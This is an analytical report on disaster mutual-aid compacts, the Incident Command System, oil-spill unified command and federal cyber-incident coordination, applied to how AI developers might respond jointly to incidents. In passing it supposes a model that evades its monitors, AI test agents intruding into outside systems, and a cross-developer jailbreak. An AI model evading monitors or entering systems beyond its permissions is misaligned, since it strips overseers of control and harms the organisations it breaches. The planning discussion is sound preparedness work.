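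Many local officials had barely heard of EMAC. Teams from Florida and New York reached counties in southern Mississippi where officials were not expecting them, and spent their first hours explaining the system. A South Carolina National Guard unit told GAO that it "wasted valuable time" waiting for local authorities to assign it work. The receiving state had operational control, but this was of little use where no one was ready to direct the arriving teams.

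Two states offered help to Louisiana or Mississippi and kept preparing their people during the several days they waited for an answer. They were turned down and could not recover what they had spent. Their officials said they would be slower to mobilise next time without a signed agreement.

Repayment went worse. EMAC's rules called for payment within 30 days of the end of a mission, but the states that helped Florida in 2004 waited ten months to get all their money back. By mid-2007, 57 percent of the bill for missions in Louisiana and Mississippi, about $119 million, was still unpaid. The assisting states were partly to blame. Eleven months after Katrina, 37 of them had not sent Louisiana their claims, and one state could not prove what equipment it had lost because it had not listed its equipment before leaving. EMAC's manual did not explain which costs were reasonable, so states also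 disagreed about what they could charge.

Louisiana got a $70 million federal advance and used almost $25 million of it to repay other states. Mississippi's officials did not know such advances existed, and the state had paid only 38 percent of its $113 million bill. The Virginia State Police put off or cancelled purchases of ammunition and uniforms while they waited for $1.8 million. Some state and local officials told GAO the delays had made them reconsider how much help to give in future.

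Iowa's National Guard sent a water purification unit under the ordinary EMAC process in September 2005, and the state did not receive its money until October 2006. South Carolina's Guard troops did similar work, but in a status that let the Defense Department pay directly, and the state had its money within a month. The difference suggests that much of the delay came from the billing process and the requesting state's shortage of cash, rather than from disputes over the work.

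EMAC's leaders improved the request form and clarified which costs were eligible. They also dropped the 30-day payment rule, which the states could not meet. Some states also arranged particular missions in advance. Florida's National Guard has an agreement with North Carolina for aircraft to evacuate patients from the Florida Keys, so it doesn't have to search the whole network when a storm approaches. Louisiana's Guard made similar arrangements with Arkansas for security staff and with Oklahoma for help distributing supplies. These agreements specify the number of people, the place of arrival, their lodging and a local contact, details that caused trouble in 2005.

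### California's free aid

California's cities, counties and state agencies have a much simpler arrangement. Under the *California Disaster and Civil Defense Master Mutual Aid Agreement*, which Governor Earl Warren signed in November 1950, they help one another in disasters, generally without charge.

| | EMAC | California's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The requesting state, unless the two states agree otherwise or the assisting state donates its help | The assisting party, unless state law or another agreement provides for repayment |
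| When a party may refuse | When it needs the resources for its own reasonable protection | When helping would deplete its own resources unreasonably |
| Who directs the work | The receiving state assigns tasks, and the crews' regular leaders keep command | The responsible local official where the incident happens |
| How a party leaves | It repeals its law and gives 30 days' notice | It files a notice or resolution, which takes effect after 20 days |

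The agreement is only a few pages long and leaves the practical details to separate operational plans. A new plan applies to a party 20 days after the party receives a copy, unless the party declines. A city council therefore doesn't have to act for a plan to apply, and it can decline one plan without leaving the system.

Free aid avoids the invoices that caused so much trouble after Katrina. It presumably works because neighbouring fire departments expect to need each other many times over the years, and the favours roughly even out. A department that only gave aid would have less reason to stay in the agreement. The *California Fire Service and Rescue Emergency Mutual Aid Plan* (2023), from the governor's emergency office (Cal OES), tells agencies to use up their local resources within reason before calling for outside help, to discourage overuse. Agencies must also submit a list of their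 people and equipment every year so coordinators know what is available.

California has added exceptions for long or expensive deployments. The state may repay departments after the governor proclaims a disaster, and a separate agreement with five federal agencies covers local crews at wildfires. The state's water utilities adopted CalWARN's *WARN 2007 Omnibus Mutual Assistance Agreement* (2007), which provides for reimbursement from the start. The governor's powers can also make aid compulsory. According to Cal OES, aid is obligatory in a war emergency and may be in a state of emergency.

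### Electric companies

Companies also make these agreements, sometimes without a government requiring it. Electric utilities have sent one another repair crews after storms for decades. Norwich Public Utilities, a municipal utility in Connecticut, explains that a company whose system is working more or less normally offers people and equipment to one whose system is not. Electrical Industry's *Hydro Ottawa, Powerstream Join North Atlantic Mutual Assistance Group* describes a regional group in Canada and the northeastern United States whose members serve more than 36 million customers and help one another on a not-for-profit basis.

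Utilities join these agreements because no company can afford to keep enough line workers on the payroll for the worst storm in thirty years, but dozens of companies together already employ that many. Most utilities also have their own service areas, so a company that helps its neighbour does not lose customers to it.

Cyberattacks required a different arrangement. Monken, Maymi and colleagues (2018) found in *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* that the utilities' regional groups had a legal and financial structure for sharing help, but used it only for ordinary resources such as bucket trucks, line workers, poles and wires. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), in which utility chief executives and trade association leaders work with the federal government, had studied destructive cyberattacks overseas and run exercises at home. It recommended a Cyber Mutual Assistance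 programme, which began in 2016, so that a company could call on its peers' experts if an attack was more than its own staff could handle.

To join, a utility signs a non-disclosure agreement and appoints a coordinator, who must be a senior employee with the technical knowledge and authority to request or offer help. The coordinator can contact one other member or all of them, but no member has to respond. Help is meant to be short-term and advisory, and the utility that receives it reimburses the helpers' expenses. Advice is probably easier to offer than hands-on repair, because the receiving utility's staff still operate the equipment and the helpers are less likely to cause a blackout.

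The ESCC's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (2016) defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything a visitor sees on a computer screen. Members may use it only for the programme, except that a company that learns of a threat while helping another may use the information to protect its own systems. If a court or agency demands confidential information, the company must notify the other members within five business days and can comply seven business days after that. A member can leave on ten days' notice, but its confidentiality duties last another ten years.

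The agreement doesn't specify who pays, who is liable for damage or who directs the visiting experts, so members have to settle those points separately. Changing it requires every participant's written consent, which must be difficult with so many members. *Industry Leader to Testify*, testimony given to Congress for the Edison Electric Institute in December 2025, put the membership at more than 190 organisations. They include gas companies, cooperatives and Canadian utilities, and together serve more than 80 percent of American electricity customers.

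It is less clear how well the programme would work in an emergency. *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026), from the American Public Power Association (APPA), marks the programme's first ten years by describing alerts about incidents, briefings on new threats, and playbooks and software tools for new members. It gives no example of one utility sending staff to another during an attack, and EEI's testimony describes the members as ready for a "potential" incident. The everyday activities may still be valuable. APPA adds that members meet in person twice a year to train and get to know each other, so a coordinator who calls for help might already know the person they are calling.

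A regulated utility may also need permission before it gives away equipment. New York's regulator dealt with this in 2021 by approving transfers under the programme in advance (S&P Global, 2021).

Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities*, an opinion piece, argues that cyber mutual aid does not work. It focuses mainly on the control systems that run substations and power plants, which require different skills from office computer networks. The author could not tell from the attendance list of the workshop that Monken and colleagues describe whether enough control-system experts took part. That list, from a one-day workshop in March 2016, is weak evidence about a programme with 190 members. But the general point is fair, since even an excellent visiting expert may not know a particular plant's equipment.

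### The nuclear operators' shared warehouses

American nuclear operators chose to share emergency equipment that no single plant owns. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency equipment at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, and several reactors melted down. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required American plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they were designed for. Each plant keeps portable pumps and generators on site but needs outside help if the emergency continues.

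Nuclear plant operators built two warehouses of emergency equipment, near Memphis and Phoenix. According to GlobeNewswire's *Nuclear Industry Opens Memphis Response Center to Enhance Plant Safety* (2014), each holds five full sets of generators, pumps and hoses, with four ready to leave at any time, and can deliver them to any American plant within 24 hours. The couplings are standardised, so a pump from Memphis should fit a reactor in Ohio. The Washington Examiner's *Memphis center to help in case of nuclear disaster* says the Memphis warehouse is a few minutes from the airport, where FedEx cargo planes could collect the equipment. Technicians can come with the equipment to help the plant's staff set it up.

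Each of the two warehouses cost about $40 million to set up and costs about $4 million a year to run. If the companies divided the bill equally among the 100 reactors operating in 2014, each reactor's share would be $800,000 at the start and $80,000 a year. A private set of spare equipment for every plant would have cost far more.

Regulation gave the operators a strong reason to take part, and they already had experience of sharing. One of the two companies in the alliance that runs the warehouses had managed a common stock of spare parts for more than 30 years, according to Cision's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Developing Regional Response Centers to Deliver Emergency Equipment*. Every nuclear operating company signed a contract with the alliance. The operators had also just seen an accident in another country lead to expensive new rules at home, so each had an interest in preventing a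 meltdown at anyone else's plant.

Unlike the utilities' cyber programme, the warehouse programme is inspected. Under the NRC's *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies Order*, inspectors examine it every three years, alternating between the two sites. They can verify that a pump exists and works, but it is harder to verify another company's promise to lend three engineers.

### When everyone needs help at once

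Mutual aid works best when an emergency affects some members and leaves others free to help. Hurricanes fit this description fairly well. Katrina overwhelmed Louisiana and Mississippi, but Illinois still had firefighters to spare.

A pandemic can leave no state with responders to spare. When GAO asked emergency managers about an influenza pandemic, several said that EMAC would probably not work. They would be reluctant to send people into a contaminated area and might need those people at home when the disease arrived. They also doubted that responders would volunteer, and the compact gives states no power to compel them. Smaller shortages happen as well. National Guard officials in Florida and South Carolina told GAO that deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan had reduced the resources they had available for disasters at home.

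The clause that lets a party keep the resources it needs is likely to matter most in the worst emergencies. Removing it would not help much, because few governors would agree to leave their own state unprotected, and those who agreed might break their promise under pressure.

Members can also prepare for simultaneous need by recruiting distant partners, who are less likely to suffer the same storm, or by paying for a reserve that nobody needs at home, as the nuclear operators did. Southern Company, which operates nuclear plants, says the warehouses can support up to four reactors across several sites, so a disaster that disabled six would still force someone to choose which ones to support.

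Distance offers little protection against a cyberattack. If hundreds of utilities run the same vulnerable software, an attacker can hit utilities in Maine and Arizona on the same morning, and every company will want to keep its own experts. Even a utility that has not been attacked may decline to lend them in case it is next. A jailbreak that works on several AI developers' models would create the same problem.

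Someone then has to decide which requests come first. Participants in Monken and colleagues' workshop asked who would lead the response if an attack hit a utility that supplies a military base, and whether the base would take priority over private customers. The ESCC says that industry executives and government officials would resolve conflicts together, including those over how to distribute limited resources. But members of the cyber programme can decline any request, so ranking the requests would not guarantee that any experts are available to send.

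## Where incident command has worked and where it has failed

Even when enough helpers arrive, someone has to get them working as one organisation, and researchers disagree about how well ICS does this. Its defenders have mostly studied fire departments at routine work, and most of the criticism comes from studies of hurricanes and earthquakes.

### A flexible hierarchy in one fire department

The most favourable evidence comes from Bigley and Roberts (2001), two management researchers who studied a large California fire department. They interviewed firefighters, watched routine operations and built an explanation from what they saw. The department had many ranks and written procedures, yet it adapted quickly as fires changed. Organisation theorists generally expected a bureaucracy like this to run well in stable conditions and badly in changeable ones. Bigley and Roberts called the arrangement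 an "adjustable hierarchy", according to Chang's (2015) doctoral dissertation, *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*.

Part of the explanation is that the organisation chart was temporary. Officers added sections and supervisors as a fire grew and closed them as it shrank. If the plan failed, for example because a roof was about to collapse, the commander could pull everyone out and build a new organisation around a different plan. FireRescue1, a trade publication, draws on the same study to warn that a commander who fills every box on the chart may leave too few people to fight the fire. An AI developer with only a dozen people who understand a model well could easily make this mistake by giving half of them supervisory roles.

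People also switched roles. A captain might command an incident for ten minutes, then supervise one side of the building once a chief arrived. A crew that came to put out a fire might spend the next hour searching for people. This is much easier when everyone has trained for the same jobs.

Commanders could hand decisions to whoever had the relevant expertise without changing anyone's rank. If a junior firefighter once worked at a burning chemical plant, the commander may let that person decide which valve to close first. The commander is still formally in charge and can take the decision back. Responders to an AI incident would need to delegate this way often, since the person who best understands a model's odd behaviour may be a fairly junior researcher.

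Bigley and Roberts also found that crews could improvise within limits. Crews could depart from a routine or use a tool in an unusual way, as long as they served the commander's objectives and did not endanger anyone else. Freelancing was still forbidden. To improvise safely, crews needed to know what everyone else was doing, so officers worked hard to keep a shared and accurate picture of the fire.

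These findings explain how a hierarchy can be flexible, but they don't show that ICS produces better results than another system would. Bigley and Roberts studied a single department, whose members had the same employer and similar training. They concluded only that organisations based on ICS "may perform more reliably under extreme conditions" than others.

### Objections from disaster researchers

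Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes (1990) studied what happens when other organisations join a response, reviewing eight disasters and interviewing local responders from different backgrounds. Organisations that said they used ICS applied it quite differently. Information was lost each time command passed to another officer between operational periods, so the new commander had to catch up. ICS also gave the fire department so much prominence that other organisations became isolated. They argued that many private organisations and some public ones were very unlikely to accept "a subordinate role to an incident commander from a fire department".

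Hanley (1990), an experienced ICS user, replied that the system has well-documented procedures for transferring command and for coordinating several agencies. Chang adds that unified command lets organisations share decisions. These are good answers to the charge that ICS was badly designed, but a tired commander can still rush a documented handover. Unified command also does little for an organisation that only lends people, and engineers from an AI developer might resent taking assignments from a chief from a competitor.

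Quarantelli (2002) went further, arguing from about forty years of disaster research that nobody can really be "in charge" at the height of a crisis, because information is missing, rumours are wrong and too many different groups are involved. He thought coordination mattered more than control. Neal and Phillips (1995) reached a similar view from the Loma Prieta earthquake in California and Hurricane Andrew, and recommended looser arrangements in which new groups can form as needs appear.

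There are at least two replies. First, the absence of a central command also causes trouble. *The Incident Command System*, a student paper by Nash, reviews research which found that the lack of one early in the 2023 Maui wildfires worsened coordination between police, fire and state agencies. In the Fire Engineering case, a chemical spill in 1991, more than 60 people volunteered for the command. A command of five was presumably better than having all of them coordinate as equals.

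The other reply is that ICS is less centralised than Quarantelli supposed. Chang tested this by comparing two official ICS documents and three online courses with textbook descriptions of two kinds of organisation. "Mechanistic" organisations rely on fixed ranks, rules and jobs, while people in "organic" ones adjust their jobs to the situation and to each other. Chang found that ICS has features of both, but more of the mechanistic kind. Chang also identified nine points at which users' decisions make it more mechanistic or more organic, and asked 28 experienced users how they made these decisions in medium-sized disasters. They said that they improvised and that supervisors at several levels made decisions themselves. They also said that personal relationships, as well as qualifications, affected who got a leading job.

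Chang found the interviewees partly through one another's referrals, so they may have had similar opinions. Chang, a former fire officer, also warns of a possible bias towards the system's mechanistic side. Still, the interviews fit what Bigley and Roberts saw and weaken the claim that ICS requires one person to make every decision.

A narrower criticism has held up better. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters to which FEMA had sent its urban search-and-rescue task forces. They concluded that ICS could organise a range of emergency work, but that it worked best when the responders already belonged to one community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or unplanned activities emerged. They therefore expected that the federal attempt to use ICS for all disaster management would probably not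 succeed as intended.

This is more useful than Quarantelli's argument to someone designing a new arrangement, because it identifies where ICS should work. Security engineers at different AI developers are probably fairly close to being one community. They use similar tools, and many of them routinely trace intruders through networks. But working out why a model has started to evade its monitors is not routine for anyone, and the people who do it may never have met the security engineers.

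### Trust between organisations

*From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (IBM Center for the Business of Government, 2007) describes ICS as a "hierarchical network". A commander assigns work through a chain of command, but the work goes to a network of independent organisations, most of which the commander did not choose and cannot discipline. Moynihan (2009) studied the same cases and found that the variety of organisations, the way they shared authority and the trust between them all affected how well the hierarchy worked.

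Trust matters because people in an emergency constantly act on information they have no time to check. If a police officer says a street is clear, a fire chief who knows the officer can send a crew at once, while a chief who doesn't may send somebody to look first. The chief can learn whom to ask from a shared organisation chart, but it gives little reason to believe the answer.

The 2007 report says the model has been remarkably successful over three decades "when used appropriately". That qualification makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can blame almost any failure on inappropriate use. Moynihan's cases are more helpful where they show how people learned to use ICS well. In 2002 and 2003, state and federal agencies in California formed a task force against exotic Newcastle disease, which kills poultry. Moynihan found that ICS reduced uncertainty by giving the agencies a common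 way to manage the work and by limiting each agency's independence. The outbreak lasted for months, so people who were new to ICS could learn it on the job, which an AI developer would not have time to do during a three-day intrusion.

### Hurricane Katrina and the Pentagon

ICS was already the national standard when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, but the response had several separate commands. Moynihan counted at least three, and *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023), a study of crisis management teams, counted four.

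The division was partly legal. The homeland security secretary's chief representative had no authority over the official who could legally assign tasks to federal agencies. Active-duty troops answered to a general, while National Guard troops answered to their governors. Each group could follow ICS correctly, with its own commander, staff and plan, without producing a joint response. Two commands might send helicopters to the same roof, neither knowing that people on the next street were still waiting. Unified command is meant to prevent this, but the top officials have to agree to it.

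Neal and Webb (2006) observed the response at length and then interviewed responders. They found that different levels of government used ICS differently and that many people had too little training in it. Federal staff taught the system on the spot, but this did not seem to help people who had never heard of it before the storm. Organisations went back to their own ways of working. Neal and Webb concluded that ICS and NIMS both needed to be redesigned for complex disasters.

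Other researchers put less of the blame on ICS. Howitt and Leonard (2006), whose analysis Nash summarises, suggested other causes, including poor advance planning, weak elected leaders, unqualified crisis managers and the failure to mobilise what was needed to evacuate residents. Moynihan also argued against judging ICS by extreme cases. ICS could not have supplied the missing buses, but so many people's unfamiliarity with the system, the same weakness Buck and colleagues described, would have caused trouble in a smaller disaster too.

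The response to the attack on the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, went much better. The Arlington County Fire Department in Virginia took command within minutes of the crash and directed federal, military, state and neighbouring local agencies. At 9:55 a.m., the incident commander ordered crews away from the damaged section because it was about to collapse. The section fell two minutes later, and no responder was hurt. An order like that works only if crews from many organisations hear it and obey it immediately.

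In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, considered the response mainly a success. It credited ICS, but also the trust and strong professional relationships among the responders and their regional approach to emergencies. Many of the agencies had trained and worked together at large public events. They were already preparing jointly for the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings later that month.

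The Commission also explained that the Pentagon was an easier case than the World Trade Center because it was a single site, close to the ground and fairly easy to secure. Even so, some crews went without being dispatched, and communications were poor. Katrina is even harder to compare with the Pentagon, because a hurricane covers thousands of square miles and knocks out the responders' own buildings and radios. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference was due to ICS. It does suggest that familiarity and a clear lead agency are worth having, since the Pentagon responders had both and the Katrina responders often had neither.

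One success in New York that week was the replacement of the city's emergency operations centre. The attacks forced the city to abandon its centre at 7 World Trade Center, and within three days a new one was fully working on a pier on the Hudson River. Nash treats this as evidence that ICS is flexible. But an operations centre coordinates and does not command, so staff who already knew what the old centre had done and whom to call may deserve more of the credit than ICS.

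### Organisations unlike fire departments

AI developers resemble research institutes more than fire departments, so the mixed experience of other newcomers to ICS is relevant. Decker (2011) surveyed 728 organisations in Ohio and found that most people who had taken basic ICS training thought it useful. But nearly all the respondents from public works departments, which look after things like roads and drains, said they seldom or never used ICS in their daily work, so they would have little practice with it when a disaster happened.

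California's state fire agency often shares command with organisations that are unfamiliar with ICS and apparently uncomfortable using it, according to *Examining the utility of ICS*, a research project on the agency's experience. The project attributes this to imposing a wildfire system on organisations with very different missions.

Scientists at the U.S. Geological Survey, which monitors volcanoes, normally have a good deal of independence. Moran, Neal and Murray (2024), whom Nash cites, found that a large eruption would require them to switch to a more hierarchical structure. Because such responses are rare, staff mostly improvise the switch with help from outsiders, which causes a lot of confusion. A developer whose researchers normally choose their own projects could expect similar confusion the first time an incident commander told them what to work on.

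The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, used incident command in the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, published by the IBM Center for the Business of Government, describes how the agency adapted the system's roles to its own needs in a structure it called incident management. In a new epidemic, much of the work is finding out what is happening, and the scientists who can do that may not be the best people to run logistics. This is only one case, but it is probably a closer model for AI developers than a wildfire.

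Butsch, Bell and Warren (2025), in *The incident command self-managed organization*, propose combining ICS with self-management, in which companies have very few managers and staff near the work make most of the decisions. They warn that such companies can suffer paralysis, duplicated work or conflict under stress if nobody knows who has the final say. Their hybrid might suit a research laboratory that wants a hierarchy only in emergencies. It is only a proposal, though, and the Geological Survey's experience suggests that staff would need to practice switching between the two modes.

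### How thin the evidence is

Chang complains that many people have written about ICS but few have collected data on it. Jensen and Waugh (2014), in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*, similarly distinguish what people think they know about the system from what they still need to find out. Jensen and Thompson (2016) review the methods and results of the existing studies and call the literature scant, though growing. The studies used different methods, but together they suggest that ICS "may be limited in its usefulness".

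The defenders' broadest evidence is Cole's (2000) survey of senior California users, *The Incident Command System*. Respondents particularly valued the ready-made hierarchy, common terms, modular structure, action plans and limits on span of control. Unlike Bigley and Roberts, Cole asked people who had used ICS in complex disasters, and concluded that it could handle an incident of any size. But Cole was an assistant chief in the state's forestry and fire department, the respondents had built careers on the system, and the survey was unlikely to include people who had tried ICS and given it up. Even these respondents reported that agencies and regions applied it differently.

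Better studies would be hard to do. Researchers have no agreed measure of an effective emergency response. Since federal preparedness money depends on adopting ICS, few American agencies without it are left for comparison. The defenders also tend to study small emergencies and the critics large ones, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the system from the effect of the disaster's size.

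### Conditions for success

No study has tested the following conditions against one another, but the research gives some support to each. A reader can check for them in any setting where several organisations might use ICS.

- **Practice together.** The people who would respond have used ICS with each other on ordinary incidents or in exercises, and most of them still hold the same jobs.
- **Familiar tasks.** Most of the work is routine for the people assigned to it, even if the incident as a whole is new.
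- **One command.** Everyone with legal authority over the incident has agreed in advance to join the same command, and no senior official is likely to set up a second one.
- **Acceptance by outsiders.** Organisations from other professions, including private ones, are willing to take assignments from a commander who is not one of their own.
- **Room for expertise.** A commander can let a junior specialist decide a technical question, and teams know how far they may depart from the plan.
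- **Time to learn.** Anyone new to the system can learn it before the incident, or the incident will last long enough for them to learn it during the response.

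## Joint responses that included private companies

Oil-spill responders have to share command with a company that owns the leaking equipment, knows best how to shut it down and may owe billions of dollars for having caused the spill. American law has detailed rules for this arrangement, which fire departments rarely face. Federal agencies that respond to cyberattacks also depend on companies but have much less power over them. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, rival companies did most of the work, and nobody was in command.

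### The responsible party's place in the command

In American law, the company liable for an oil spill, usually the owner or operator of the ship, pipeline or well, is called the responsible party and has to pay for the clean-up. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, also makes operators prepare for their worst plausible spill by signing contracts with clean-up firms. When oil starts leaking, the company may therefore have boats and crews on the way before any government does.

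The company can also share command. The federal regulation for these emergencies, the *National Oil and Hazardous Substances Pollution Contingency Plan* (National Contingency Plan), puts a federal on-scene coordinator (OSC) in charge of each response. The coordinator is normally a Coast Guard officer on the coast and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official inland. The coordinator, the state and the responsible party work together in a structure such as a unified command, "where the OSC maintains authority", according to the text on the legal site FindLaw.

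Under that clause, the federal coordinator can overrule the others, whereas in a wildfire's unified command nobody ranks above the members. If the spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct all federal, state and private efforts to remove the oil. Suppose a damaged tanker is leaking outside a harbour. The owner wants to tow it in and pump out the oil in calm water, while the state fears for its oyster beds. The Coast Guard coordinator listens to both and decides where the tanker goes, and the owner must follow that decision.

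Most spills don't require such forceful action. According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Objectives*, part of a training course, the coordinator can decide against a federal response if the company or a local agency is already taking suitable action and the spill is not a significant threat. If the company can't or won't act, the government can pay for the clean-up from a trust fund and recover the money from the company later, so work can start before anyone settles who was to blame.

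### Deepwater Horizon and what only BP could do

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the well, about 5,000 feet below the surface, until July 15. By then the response involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels, according to *Decision-making within the Unified Command*, a staff paper from the presidential commission that investigated the spill.

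The Coast Guard set up a regional headquarters, the Unified Area Command, on April 23. The command's members eventually included the federal government, Louisiana, Alabama, Mississippi, Florida and BP, according to *Unified Command*, an account on the website of IADC, a drilling contractors' association.

The government could direct BP but had no way to replace it. BP and its contractors had the drilling ships, the underwater robots, the engineers and the records of how the well was built. No federal agency owned equipment that could close a well a mile underwater. In May, the interior secretary threatened to push BP out of the way. The next day, Admiral Thad Allen, the National Incident Commander, asked what the government would replace it with.

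In practice, BP's engineers proposed ways to stop the leak, and officials reviewed and approved them. At first, the government's offshore regulator had few people who could challenge BP's plans. In May, Energy Secretary Steven Chu brought in a group of well-known scientists and engineers, some with oil and gas experience. Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill* recounts the commission staff's finding that Chu's group had no formal role in the unified command. At BP's Houston headquarters, the group worked 15 floors away from the other federal officials. One of the regulator's staff, who was there from late April to early July, never dealt with the scientists and had no idea what they were working on.

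The scientists had more influence by July, and officials, who had held the final decision since April, could now also check BP's reasoning. That month BP fitted a new cap and closed it, but the pressure inside rose less than expected. Oil may have been escaping underground, where it could break through the seabed, and in that case BP should reopen the cap at once. Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist, modeled the reservoir overnight and found a harmless explanation, that it had lost pressure during nearly three months of flow. Officials kept the well closed and continued to watch it.

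### The dispute over how much oil was escaping

Officials badly underestimated the leak, putting it at 1,000 barrels a day and then, from April 28, at 5,000. In August, government scientists estimated that it had started at about 62,000. According to Grist (2010), the commission staff traced an early official figure to a rough guess by one government scientist who was not an expert in measuring flow.

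The error made the government look either incompetent or dishonest. The commission staff suggested, in a passage in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), that it may also have made the well harder to close. In late May, BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well. On the first evening, a BP engineer texted that more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing, too much for the method to work. The public estimate was still 5,000. The attempt failed. BP told officials that the mud had probably escaped through damage inside the well, which made them afraid to close it from the top. They might have doubted this explanation if they had known how fast the oil was flowing.

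The work on the surface probably suffered less. Responders told the commission staff that they had sized the response for a worst case regardless of the official estimate, according to staff text reproduced by Power Line, a conservative blog. But the worst-case figures were not public, so people outside the response could not judge whether the preparations were large enough.

BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate, because federal fines rise with every barrel. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates. In mid-May 2010, a Purdue University professor had used only a short video of the leak to estimate the flow at about 70,000 barrels a day, which was more accurate than the official figure. The dispute over the spill's total size continued in court until 2015, when a judge settled on 3.19 million barrels, more than BP had argued for and less than the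 government had.

An AI developer could face the same conflict of interest. It may be the only organisation that can count how many systems its agents entered, and each additional system could increase what it owes. Responders would want to get the raw logs early and have someone outside the company who could read them.

### Who was in charge?

The Coast Guard and BP briefed reporters together for weeks, which made it hard to tell whether the government was supervising BP or speaking for it. The administration ended the joint briefings in early June.

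Allen's title, National Incident Commander, probably misled members of the public who saw him on television, because it sounds like the person who gives the orders. The regulation said little about the job. Grist reports that Allen treated it mainly as national coordination and dealing with politicians and the press, and left practical decisions to the regional command.

State and local officials were used to hurricanes, in which state and local governments direct the response and federal agencies support them. Under oil-spill law, the federal government directs the response and state and local governments support it. A review on the website of the National Response Team, the committee of federal agencies that plans for spills, attributes part of the trouble to officials' unfamiliarity with the 1990 act. Louisiana, for instance, wanted to build long sand barriers off its coast. Many of the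 federal experts doubted the barriers would work. After strong political pressure, Allen approved part of the scheme at BP's expense, but the barriers caught very little oil.

The same review judges the National Contingency Plan "a sound framework" that left responders enough freedom to deal with surprises. It seems to be Allen's own report, so it is not neutral. Another review, commissioned and published by the Coast Guard in 2011, was more critical of preparation. It found that the service's spill expertise had declined as other duties took priority, and that local plans had not prepared for a disaster of this kind. The law set out the authority clearly enough, but many of the people who had to accept it had never used it or even heard of it.

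### The oil companies' shared equipment

When BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, the company had to design and build much of its containment equipment while the oil was flowing. That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1 billion on a containment system that would be ready before the next blowout. They set up the Marine Well Containment Company to own and maintain it. BP joined and contributed equipment from Macondo. Smaller operators formed a second group around Helix, a contractor whose vessels had worked at the well.

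Regulators gave the companies a strong reason to join. After the spill, operators had to show that they could obtain containment equipment before drilling a deepwater well in the Gulf. The arrangement resembles the nuclear operators' warehouses. The oil companies were competitors, but sharing a cap for a leaking well reveals little about where a company plans to drill. AI developers could probably share spare computing capacity or log analysis tools on similar terms more easily than they could share people who know how their models work.

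### PPD-41 and the Unified Coordination Group

Federal officials have no comparable power to direct a company after a cyberattack. The rules for a major one come from the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 or PPD-41. It has special arrangements for "significant" incidents, which are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or certain other national interests. Three federal agencies each lead one part of the work:

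- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), for the Justice Department, leads the threat response. Investigators collect evidence, identify the attackers and look for ways to disrupt them.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads the asset response, now through CISA. Its specialists help victims protect and repair their systems, and look for other organisations with the same weakness.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence, including what agencies know about the attackers and what they still need to find out.

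A private company that has been attacked still runs its own recovery. It decides how to keep its business going, what to tell customers and how to meet its legal duties, and the government usually takes no part in these decisions.

For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House committees can order this, or at least two of the relevant agencies can request it. The government must form a group if the incident affects certain companies whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The group normally includes the three lead agencies and the agencies responsible for affected industries, and it may invite state governments, foreign partners or private companies.

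The group has no power of command, although its name resembles "unified command." The directive leaves every agency's authority and chain of command unchanged, and each agency keeps operational control of its own people unless agency heads agree otherwise. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lets each agency decide when to restart its own systems, even when an attack affects several agencies. The budget office and the lead agencies can only send an agency a written recommendation. The group passes disputes it can't settle to the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials under the National Security Council.

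Suppose attackers have broken into a chain of hospitals. The FBI wants to watch the intruders for another day to identify them, CISA wants to shut them out immediately, and the hospitals want their patient records back. The coordination group can bring everyone onto one call to work out a plan, but the hospitals decide what happens on their own computers. If they refuse, an agency that still wants to act needs another legal power, such as a court order.

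The annex also has requirements that a group of AI developers could copy. Each agency must name a trained senior executive for the group and keep a pool of people qualified in NIMS. Agencies must practise the procedures in exercises. When a group dissolves, officials have 30 days to report on how it performed.

An intrusion like the one by OpenAI's test agents would fit the directive's definition of a cyber incident, which doesn't require a human attacker. But the division of roles might be awkward, because the FBI would be investigating the company whose help CISA needed to protect the victim. Federal responders also generally let an affected organisation decide how to notify others, so a developer that wanted to keep quiet could delay a warning its rivals needed.

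### SolarWinds and Exchange

The agencies had to use these arrangements twice within a few months. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had entered its network through an update to software from SolarWinds, which many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 SolarWinds customers had installed the update, but the intruders went further into only a small fraction of them. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group, with support from the National Security Agency. In January the agencies said the intruders were probably Russian.

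Private companies had taken some of the most important steps. FireEye found the intrusion and published its technical signs so that others could check for them. It then worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers internet domain names, to take over a domain the intruders were using. This let them switch off the malicious code on many infected systems. Federal agencies had gone months without noticing the intruders in their own networks.

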